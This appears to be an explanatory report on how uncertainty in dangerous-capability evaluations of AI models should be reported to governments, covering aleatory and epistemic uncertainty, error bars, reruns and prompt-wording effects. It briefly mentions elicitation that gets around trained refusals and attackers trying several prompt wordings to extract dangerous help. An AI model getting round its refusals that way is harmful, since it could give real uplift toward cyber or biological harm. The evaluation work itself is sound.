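# Reporting uncertainty in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI to governments

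## Dangerous-capability reports and the two kinds of uncertainty

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, usually involving cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. AI companies and state institutes run these tests, often just before the release of a new model, and officials use the results to decide whether to prepare, regulate or wait. The officials receive a score, a range, a forecast or a verbal judgement, all of which are uncertain. Some of this uncertainty comes from chance, because a model that solves a task on one attempt may fail it on the next. There is also uncertainty from ignorance, since the evaluator may have picked the wrong task, or a more skilful tester might have got the same model to do more.

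The word "model" has two senses in this field. "The model is uncertain" could mean that the AI system gives different answers to the same question, or that the evaluator doubts the analysis. Here, "AI model" always means the trained system under test, and "statistical model" or "analysis" means the evaluator's assumptions about how the scores were produced.

### From test item to capability threshold

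A common format for testing cyber skills is the capture-the-flag challenge, which *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes. That paper comes from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the AI model has to find it. Scoring is automatic because the model either returns the flag or does not. Each challenge is one test item, and each attempt at it is one run. AI models usually compose their output partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how varied it is, so ten runs of one item might produce six flags and four failures.

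An AI model on its own only produces output such as text. To let it work on a computer, the evaluator builds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a prompting procedure and a way to recover from errors. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, includes building a good scaffold, improving prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, and getting around the refusals that developers train into their products. In an account of its first year or so of testing, UK AISI wrote that it was still a long way from claiming to elicit as much ability as a well-motivated attacker could.

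Biology is harder to test, because a direct test of whether an AI model can help someone cause an outbreak would itself be dangerous. Evaluators use proxies instead. Experts may write questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and a marking guide. A second AI model then grades the answers, and human experts calibrate the grader. Evaluators may also run a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a harmless but related task with the AI model and others attempt it with existing tools such as internet search. The question set costs little and covers many topics, but it measures what the AI model can answer, and a government wants to know what a novice could do with those answers. The AI Security Institute warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone for similar reasons. Its expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe an AI model at length, is closer to real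 use, but the testers usually try each scenario only once, so they learn almost nothing about how the outcome varies.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said it will act, which links the test to a decision. UK AISI aimed to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and to define in advance which results would count as above it. But a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because finding the flag shows that the AI model can do it, while failing to find it may mean either that the model can't or that the scaffold was poor.

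Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this asymmetry into mathematics. They place danger on a single scale, write $y_t$ for the AI model's true level, and take as the estimate $\hat{y}$ the highest level at which any test succeeded. They assume that tests above the true level always fail, so $\hat{y}$ can never exceed $y_t$: it is a lower bound. How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, $r$. In the simplest case, where $r$ is the same at every level, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing of a threshold $y^*$ is

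$$1 - e^{-r(y_t - y^*)}$$

At the moment of crossing, $y_t = y^*$ and the chance of detection is zero. It reaches 63% when the AI model has gone past the threshold by $1/r$, and 95% only at about three times that distance. Detection therefore lags behind the capability, and the lag shrinks as the tests get more sensitive. Bova and colleagues concede that evaluators will usually struggle to quantify this distribution, so the formula is more useful for showing the direction of the error than for correcting a score. The lower bound can also fail in practice. UK AISI noted that evaluators can overestimate an AI model if they tune their set-up on the same tasks that they later use for the test, so it keeps the two sets separate.

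### Who tests, and who gets the results

Developers test their own AI models, and several have published policies that set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model too risky to train further or deploy. In 2024 Bova and colleagues described these policies as voluntary commitments with no explicit penalty for breaking them. State institutes provide a second opinion, but most also depend on the developers' consent.

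UK AISI was founded in November 2023 and changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. It tests AI models before release and informs the government of its findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to hand over an AI model. To show how fragile its access can be, they cite a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new AI models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days.

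The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, so the change of name doesn't reflect any finding about how capable the systems are.

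CAISSI's powers are modest. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also works with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the centre would test those three companies' models in classified environments. In a June 2026 order, President Trump also asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the framework for these reviews was still confidential, and that neither the companies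 nor the administration had to publish results or say who had taken part. No single federal statute covers this oversight, and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes a mixture of state laws and executive orders.

The European Union relies less on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate the models and to assess and reduce their risks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises this. The Commission can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and impose fines. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

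The institutes also compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego, where the UK also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is a forum for the science of evaluation, and developers are not accountable to it.

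These arrangements affect how much an evaluator can know. In UK AISI's early scheme, light automated testing took a few days, with a finished report in one to two weeks. It gave low confidence that the tests had reached the AI model's best performance. The most thorough tier, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study, could take several weeks. Thirty days of access leaves some room for that but a week does not, so the official who reads the score needs to know how long the evaluator had.

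### A die with three unseen faces

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variation that remains even when somebody fully understands the process, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference with a six-sided die. An observer has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and has to estimate the chance of a star on the next roll.

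Three answers are defensible. The probability of a star is at least 1/6, because one face certainly has one, and at most 4/6, because only two faces are certainly blank. A best guess is 1/3, the share of visible faces that have a star. Lohn calls the lower number Belief and the upper number Plausibility, both terms from an established branch of mathematics. The gap between them, 3/6, is the share of the die that the observer has not seen.

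The best guess hides that gap. Lohn calculates it as the evidence for a star divided by the evidence for and against together:

$$\frac{1/6}{1/6 + 2/6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The formula does not include the three unseen faces. An ordinary die with all six faces in view and stars on two of them also has a 1/3 chance of showing a star, but its Belief and Plausibility are 1/3 as well, and further study of the die would not change anything. Someone who hears only "one third" cannot tell which die is meant, and so cannot judge whether turning it over would be worthwhile.

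In an evaluation, the roll corresponds to the differences between runs, and the unseen faces to such questions as whether the elicitation was good enough and whether the test items resemble a real attack. More runs with the same scaffold will pin down the success rate for that scaffold, and tell the evaluator nothing about a better one. Lohn gives an example from military simulations, where an analysis may show AI models advocating the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of cases. That figure describes variation within the simulations. How real crises will develop, and how far people will defer to an AI model's advice in one, remain unknown. The mix differs between fields too. Lohn observes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them; a novel biological attack with the help of AI offers no comparable record. (How cleanly anyone can separate the two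 kinds is itself in dispute.)

Structural uncertainty is the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from the analyst's choice of method, assumptions or scoring rule. In the die example, the answer of 1/3 depends on assuming that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones. An analyst who instead gave each unseen face an even chance of being a star would expect two and a half stars on the die and answer 5/12, or about 42%. Both calculations are correct, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer either.

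A defender of ordinary probability could reply that this is no reason to give up single numbers. Anyone betting on the roll needs one, and can also state a probability distribution over the possible dice. Lohn agrees that a distribution is better than a single number, but thinks it usually imposes a shape that the evidence does not justify. He also admits that experts may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately, since they have had more practice with probability. He bases his case on communication, because a single number does not separate what the evidence supports from what it merely fails to exclude, and a government may want to act differently on each.

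### How to read a confidence interval

The range that most often accompanies a test score is a confidence interval. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, has worked with CAISSI on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve peaceful or harmful ends. The best AI models got roughly 67% of them right, by the company's own account in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. If the questions count as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one draw of 600 to another, is

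$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{600}} \approx 0.019$$

and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 63% to about 71%.

The 95% means that if Scale repeatedly drew a new set of 600 questions and calculated a range from each set in the same way, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true value. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between 63% and 71%. The true value here is the share of the whole pool of questions that the AI model would answer correctly with the same prompts and the same marking. The 95% figure also holds only if the method's assumptions do. For example, if the questions come in families, so that an AI model that gets one right tends to get the others in its family right, then 600 questions carry less information than 600 independent ones would, and the range is too narrow.

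Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get, meaning help beyond what that person already knows. The interval from 63% to 71% covers only the AI model's own accuracy, so it would be the same whether or not novices could use the answers.

### False precision

False precision means stating a figure more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports. The crudest form is reporting too many digits. If an AI model had answered 403 of the 600 chemistry questions correctly, a report could give its score as 67.17%. That figure would accurately record the result but would be misleading as a measure of ability, because the choice of questions alone makes the score uncertain by about four points either way, and one more correct answer would raise it by 0.17 points.

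An interval that covers only one source of error is harder to spot, because a range suggests that the evaluator has already dealt with the uncertainty. The chemistry interval covers only the variation from sampling questions. It leaves out marking errors, the possibility that better elicitation would raise the score, and the difference between answering questions and helping somebody make a weapon. Adding questions would narrow the interval without reducing any of these other uncertainties, so a reader could become more confident about the danger because of evidence that has nothing to do with it.

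Finally, forecasters sometimes give a single number for a question that nobody can yet answer. Lohn cites a study in which "concerned" forecasters put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.25, while "skeptics" put it at 0.001. In another estimate he quotes, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 0.0038 for human extinction from AI by 2100. The second digit of that figure is hard to take seriously when the two groups in the first study disagreed by a factor of 250. Rounding it to 0.004 would not help much, because a single probability does not show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from the forecaster's assumptions about what nobody knows. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that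 it will not. The answers would still be expert opinion, and he advises officials to be as sceptical of them as of the probability.

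## Theory: how far the two kinds can be separated

In Lohn's example, the roll of the die is chance and the unseen faces are ignorance. The two are easy to tell apart there, but harder to separate in evaluations. Statisticians have a formula that splits the uncertainty about an outcome into a part for each kind, but critics in engineering and machine learning have argued for years that the result depends on who does the splitting. The distinction is still worth keeping despite this criticism, but it needs a third category.

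### Splitting the variance

Suppose an evaluator wants to predict whether an AI model's next run at a hacking challenge will succeed. Let $Y$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $\theta$ be the success rate, meaning the share of runs that would succeed if the evaluator repeated them indefinitely. The evaluator does not know $\theta$. The variance of $Y$, which measures how widely it spreads around its average, then has two parts:

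$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \theta)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta])$$

The first part is the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew the success rate. The second part is the variance of the average outcome across the possible success rates. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) calls the first part aleatory and the second epistemic.

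Now let the rate be either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal odds. A run that succeeds with probability $\theta$ has variance $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0.09 at the lower rate and 0.25 at the higher one, so the average is 0.17. The two predictions, 0.1 and 0.5, each lie 0.2 away from their mean of 0.3, so their variance is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Together:

$$0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21$$

More runs shrink the epistemic part. Ten runs reduce it from 0.04 to about 0.008, averaged over all the results they might produce, and with enough runs it goes to zero. The aleatory part stays at 0.17 on average, however many runs the evaluator makes.

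In a particular case, the aleatory part can change too. If five of the ten runs succeed, the odds become about 165 to 1 that the rate is 0.5. The epistemic part drops to about 0.001, but the aleatory part rises to almost 0.25, because the evaluator now knows that each run is close to a coin toss. The total goes up from 0.21 to 0.25, even though the test was informative. So the aleatory part is itself an estimate, and it can be wrong. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know how random only from past records, and they learn more as the records grow.

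Haußmann and colleagues point out that the confidence interval around a test score describes ignorance about the success rate rather than chance, even though it comes from sampling. More data narrow the interval but don't reduce the randomness of each attempt. An evaluator could know the success rate to within one percentage point and still have little idea whether the next attempt will succeed.

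### The line moves with the analysis

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on the safety of engineered structures, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the analyst sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the analysis, and aleatory if the analyst sees none. The label therefore depends partly on what the analyst intends to do next.

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 review on the machine-learning conference blog ICLR Blogposts, adapts their argument to a chatbot that can ask its user questions. While the chatbot has another useful question to ask, its uncertainty about the right answer is reducible, and so epistemic. Once it stops asking, the same uncertainty counts as aleatory, until it finds another useful question and the uncertainty counts as epistemic again. An evaluator about to lose access to an AI model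 is in much the same position.

The variance formula does not prevent this. Three evaluators could agree that the next run has a 0.3 chance of success, and so agree on the total of 0.21, and still split it in three ways:

- One treats the runs as random draws at a known rate of 0.3. All 0.21 is aleatory.
- Another thinks the rate is either 0.1 or 0.5, and gets 0.17 and 0.04 as before.
- A third notes that a run is a computation. Anyone who fixed the random numbers and every detail of the software and hardware could in principle replay it exactly, so the outcome follows from facts that nobody has looked up. All 0.21 is epistemic.

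Earthquake analysts face this problem because they can treat earthquakes in a region as random, or as the product of particular faults whose number, position and stress are unknown. A US panel that reviewed their methods observed in *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press) that the average hazard comes out about the same either way. But the epistemic part of the uncertainty is much larger in the fault-based analysis, because geologists know so little about the faults. Any decision based on the spread of the hazard estimates, or even on their median, therefore depends on a choice of analysis that the panel considered essentially arbitrary.

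Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, make the same point about dice. A roll is pure chance to someone with no measurements, but would be predictable to someone who knew the die's starting position and every rotation. They conclude that analysts can tell the two kinds apart only relative to a given analysis and data. Haußmann and colleagues accept this for dice and most practical cases, but not for radioactive decay, because under standard quantum mechanics there is nothing further to measure. The randomness in an AI model's output is much more like that of a die roll, since more information would make the output easier to predict.

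The choice of analysis can sometimes change the result, though. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and that an analyst who mislabels the uncertainty may miss this dependence. Suppose two attackers each make one attempt with the AI model. If the success rate is known to be 0.3, both succeed with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$. If the rate is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, both succeed with probability $(0.1^2 + 0.5^2)/2 = 0.13$, because one attacker's success suggests that the other will succeed too. The difference, 0.04, equals the epistemic part of the variance.

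With ten attackers the gap is larger. The evaluator who assumes a known rate of 0.3 puts the probability that all ten fail at 2.8%, and the evaluator with two possible rates puts it at 17.5%. These two disagree about the world, even though they give the same forecast for a single attempt. The evaluator who thinks about replaying computations can agree with the first about any number of attempts and differ only over what to call the uncertainty.

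### Rival definitions

Specialists also disagree about what the two terms mean, even when the analysis is fixed. A review in ICLR Blogposts lists nine schools of thought, some of which contradict each other. In its main example, a learning system has narrowed the success rate to either 0 or 1, and the schools disagree about whether it has a lot of epistemic uncertainty or very little.

Only two possibilities remain in this case, one meaning certain failure and the other certain success. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of them. A third definition measures how far a case lies from the training data, which can't be determined here without more information.

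The variance formula belongs with the disagreement school. Its epistemic part is 0.25 when the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only about 0.083 when the rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An evaluator who has ruled out every rate except 0 and 1 is therefore assigned three times as much epistemic uncertainty as one who has ruled out nothing. This is reasonable as a measure of how much learning the true rate would improve the next prediction, but it is a poor measure of how much the evaluator has already learned.

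There is also a dispute over whether errors from an overly simple analysis are aleatory. If an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship, for example, more data will never remove the misfit, so one school counts it as irreducible and hence aleatory. According to the review, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard survey of the subject, counts the misfit as epistemic, because choosing a better class of analysis is also a way to reduce uncertainty. The earlier definition of structural uncertainty follows this second view.

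The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate by measurement. The review cites a study by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods that estimate the two kinds separately for an AI system's predictions. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which suggests that they mostly measured the same thing. The study covered only estimators for predictive systems, so it does not show that evaluators of dangerous capabilities would do equally badly. But it is a reason to doubt any report that gives a separate number for each kind without explaining how the numbers were calculated.

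*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes a related criticism, that researchers use the same two terms for several different quantities, and proposes starting from decision theory instead. The reviewers at ICLR Blogposts would keep the terms as rough labels, but ask anyone who uses them to specify the source of uncertainty and the task the estimate is for.

### More data and different data

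The most common shorthand is that epistemic uncertainty is the reducible kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) quotes an influential 2017 version, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and constructs a case in which it fails.

Observations can come from two regions, A and B. In region A, every observation is a fair coin flip. In region B, every observation equals the same hidden digit, which is 0 or 1 with equal odds. All the data so far come from region A, and the task is to predict an observation in region B.

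Coin flips from region A contain no information about the hidden digit, but a single observation from region B reveals it. Measured as variance, the uncertainty is 0.25, and all of it is epistemic, because anybody who knew the digit would predict perfectly. (Young uses entropy, another measure of spread, which splits in the same way.) However, no number of flips from region A can reduce this uncertainty. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, which includes this case, and the usual definition, which excludes it.

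Young's remedy is to divide uncertainty into three categories. Aleatory uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden quantity. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data of the same sort. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source. A single figure for epistemic uncertainty therefore doesn't show whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

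The example is extreme, but the problem remains if region B is rare rather than absent. If one observation in a thousand came from region B, a hundred observations would still leave about 90% of the uncertainty on average, and a thousand would leave 37%. More of the same data can even increase the epistemic term. In a more complicated simulation, Young found that it rose by about a quarter as the number of observations went from 2 to 32.

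Agreement among networks does not guarantee that epistemic uncertainty is low either. Engineers often train several networks separately and use their disagreement as a measure of this uncertainty. When Young did this with eight small networks on a noisy version of the two-region problem, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 as they all learned the same hedged answer, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

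One could object that nobody holds the literal definition, and that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data. Young replies that this concedes the point, because one then has to say which data, and that practitioners act on the literal definition whatever they profess. For example, they send uncertain cases for more sampling of the same kind, or validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. The reply seems right, but the proof establishes only that such cases can exist, not how common they are.

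Haußmann and colleagues list two sources of epistemic uncertainty that remain even with unlimited data: a misspecified analysis, and a difference between the conditions under which the data were collected and the conditions of use. Physicists have long made a similar distinction between statistical uncertainty, which falls as data accumulate, and systematic uncertainty, which persists until somebody corrects the underlying assumptions.

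Such cases are likely to arise in dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose nobody has properly elicited an AI model's ability. Its success rate with a good scaffold could be either 0.1 or 0.5, but the evaluator has used only a crude scaffold, with which the model succeeds one time in ten in either case. A thousand reruns with the crude scaffold would measure that success rate to within about two percentage points, but the epistemic variance about an attempt with a good scaffold would still be 0.04. Ten runs with the good scaffold would reduce it to about 0.008 on average.

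In practice, results from a crude scaffold usually give some information about what a better one would achieve, so reruns are sometimes useful. But the evaluator does not know in advance which scaffold is good enough, and finding out may take a series of controlled experiments on elicitation.

### What the distinction is good for

Defenders of the distinction mostly accept that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can shift. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen themselves thought sorting uncertainties within a given analysis was useful because it shows which ones someone could reduce. Li and colleagues recommend that engineers find out which unknown quantities most affect the estimated chance of failure and collect data on those first.

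Some experimental evidence supports the defenders' case. When labelling data is expensive, developers have to choose which examples to label. Gruber and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and others in which choosing examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing at random or by total uncertainty. Adding examples with high aleatory uncertainty did not help. However, a developer in that setting can obtain a label for the example in doubt, which an evaluator often cannot do.

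The argument against separating the two kinds is that a rational decision should not depend on the label. Uncertainty about a coin in the air is aleatory, and uncertainty about a coin that has landed under somebody's hand is epistemic, but the National Academies Press panel noted that a sensible person would bet the same way on both. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, agree that the distinction may not matter for a single event, since someone predicting one toss of a possibly biased coin has to combine both kinds anyway.

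Each side is right about a different kind of decision. Suppose that safeguards against an attack cost 25 units, and that without them the expected damage is 100 units times the AI model's success rate. If an official must decide today and estimates the success rate at 0.3, the expected damage is 30 units, so the official buys the safeguards. The decision is the same whether 0.3 is a known rate or the average of two equally likely rates, 0.1 and 0.5.

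Suppose the official can commission a test before deciding. If the rate is already known to be 0.3, no test can improve the decision, and it is sensible to plan for attacks that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. If the rate is either 0.1 or 0.5, a test that revealed which would let the official skip the safeguards at the lower rate, for an expected damage of 10, and buy them for 25 at the higher. The average cost would fall from 25 to 17.5, so the test is worth up to 7.5 units. Another thousand runs with the crude scaffold would be worth nothing. Young's third category is useful here because the label "epistemic" alone does not show which of the two tests is worth paying for.

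Future information can matter even if the official does not commission it. The earthquake panel reported Veneziano's result that a decision-maker needs only the average estimate if it will not change over the life of a project, but that if new evidence may change it, the possible changes should affect the decision now. The panel's example was a building that might need strengthening later. An increase in the estimated hazard could force an expensive refit, while a decrease would save little, so it may be worth building more strongly at the start. A government that expects better elicitation within months has a similar reason for caution if adding safeguards late costs much more than adding them early.

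None of this requires separating the two kinds precisely. The panel thought that fully separating them took more effort than most studies could justify, and that rough sensitivity checks were often enough for planning further work. A reactor-safety report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, suggests moving an uncertainty from one category to the other and checking whether the findings that matter for the decision change.

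*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever an experiment can reduce, so the boundary between the two kinds depends on which experiments the evaluator can run. A state institute with a week of access may be unable to fix weak elicitation that the developer could fix in a month. An official who hears that an uncertainty is irreducible should therefore find out whether that is true for every evaluator or only for the one reporting it.

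Three questions can mostly replace the two labels in an evaluation. In the answers below, "more runs" means further attempts at the same items with the same set-up, and a "different test" means one that changes the items, set-up, graders or people.

| Source of uncertainty | Will it vary next time? | Would more runs shrink it? | Would a different test shrink it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in a single attempt | Yes | No | No, for the same task and set-up |
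| Success rate estimated from few runs | The estimate will; the rate will not | Yes | Not needed |
| Selection of test items from a larger pool | Yes, if the evaluator draws new items | No | Yes: more items from the pool |
| Wording of the prompt | Yes, if the wording changes | No | Yes: several wordings |
| Elicitation weaker than an attacker's | No, with the same set-up | No | Yes, in part: a better scaffold, more tools or further training |
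| Set-up tuned on the tasks used for scoring | No | No | Yes: tasks kept apart from the tuning |
| Errors by an AI grader | Random slips will; a consistent bias will not | Random slips only | Yes: human experts regrade a sample |
| Gap between written answers and real-world help | No | No | Yes, in part: a human uplift study |
| Differences in skill between human users | Yes | No | A larger human study pins down the average; the differences remain |
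| Analyst's choice of method or scoring rule | No, if the analyst keeps the same one | No | Not by itself: a second analysis of the same data shows how much it matters |
| Tools and methods that attackers will have later | Yes | No | Only in part: a repeat evaluation when they appear |

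## Repeated test runs and their error bars

An evaluator who wants a more precise score can rerun the same items or write new ones. Reruns are usually easier, but they reduce only the error from variation between runs, which is often smaller than the error from using a limited set of items.

### Items and runs

Suppose an AI model attempts $n$ test items $K$ times each, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed. Other items would have given a different score, because some items are harder than others. Other runs of the same items would have too. If the items are independent draws from a large pool, the variance of the score is

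$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

The between-item variance, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how widely the AI model's success rates on different items spread around their average. The within-item variance, $\sigma_w^2$, is the variance of a single run, $\theta(1-\theta)$, averaged over the items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this calculation to AI evaluation from other sciences, where it is routine. (Miller works at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.)

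Take 100 items, a between-item variance of 0.16 and a within-item variance of 0.05. Together they make 0.21, which corresponds to an average success rate of 30%. The large between-item part means that the AI model nearly always solves some items and nearly never solves others. With one run per item, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{0.16}{100} + \frac{0.05}{100} = 0.0021$$

and with ten runs per item it is

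$$\frac{0.16}{100} + \frac{0.05}{1000} = 0.00165$$

With 900 extra runs, the standard error falls from 4.6 to 4.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval narrows from 9.0 points either side of the score to 8.0. Unlimited reruns would narrow it only to 7.8, because they give no information about items that the evaluator never used. If the evaluator had instead run 1,000 different items once each, the interval would be 2.8 points either side. An evaluator who wrongly treats ten runs of each of 100 items as 1,000 independent results will also report 2.8, which is far too narrow.

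Repeated runs help more when chance causes more of the variance in the score. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-item variance $\sigma_b^2$ is 1/12 and the within-item variance $\sigma_w^2$ is 1/6. Two runs per item then cut the variance of the score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against adding more runs once $\sigma_w^2/K$, where $K$ is the number of runs per item, is much smaller than $\sigma_b^2$.

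UK AISI has automated a similar decision with software, described in *Optimal stopping*, that stops rerunning an item or group of items once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public question sets, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, says the design had 200 items with ten runs each; a smaller design would save less. The software requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what a dangerous-capability test is meant to find.

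Miller advises against removing the chance element by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the AI model always give its most likely answer. If success rates on true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a question that the AI model gets right 60% of the time becomes a certain success, and one it gets right 40% of the time becomes a certain failure. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single run before the change, so the evaluator gains no precision and can no longer reduce the variance by rerunning the test. The change can also shift the score itself, from 67% to 75% in another of Miller's examples.

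### The wording of the prompt

Scores also depend on how the evaluator phrases the request. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) tested five AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks (standard sets of test items). They varied details such as the phrasing of the instructions, the answer labels and the spacing, without changing the meaning. Scores changed with the wording on every benchmark, and the ranges for different models often overlapped so much that the choice of wording could have determined which scored higher.

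Adding items does not average out the effect of wording if every item uses the same wording. With $m$ wordings, each used on all the items, the variance of the score has an additional term, $\sigma_p^2/m$. If changing the wording typically moves the overall score by two points ($\sigma_p = 0.02$), the interval for 1,000 items, each run once in one wording, widens from ±2.8 to ±4.8 points. An evaluator who has tried only one wording cannot estimate $\sigma_p$ from the results.

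Lior and colleagues recommend reporting the average and the spread of results over many wordings of a prompt. They count a sample of wordings as large enough when there is at least a 90% chance that both figures lie within 0.01 of their values for the full set. The number of wordings needed differed between AI models and between benchmarks. Finding it takes many runs, although a smaller AI model could serve as a guide for a larger one. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats each prompt template as a test item and fits a statistical model designed for small numbers of trials. In one of its tests, estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80.

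An attacker seeking dangerous help from a model can try several wordings of a prompt and keep the one that works best. A large spread in scores across wordings therefore suggests that the average understates what a persistent user could get.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Whether reruns are worth doing depends on the claim the score has to support. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes claims about two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions that could have been included.

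For benchmark accuracy, nobody is drawing questions from a pool, so the between-item term disappears and only $\sigma_w^2/(nK)$ remains. The same variances as before give these 95% intervals, in points either side of the score:

| Design | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 run each | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 items, 10 runs each | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 items, 1 run each | 1.4 | 2.8 |

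An evaluator could therefore report "30%, give or take 1.4 points" or "30%, give or take 8 points" from the same 1,000 runs, and both would be correct. Governments almost always need the wider margin, because they want to know whether an AI model can break into computers in general, not just the 100 that the evaluator set up. The choice of margin can also change a comparison between models. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

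Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading AI models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They compared the usual averages with a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of statistical model that can handle right-or-wrong answers. In a simple version, the log-odds that AI model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly are

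$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i$$

where $a_j$ is the ability of the AI model and $d_i$ is the difficulty of the question. The difficulties are draws from a bell curve, and the analysis estimates its width from the data.

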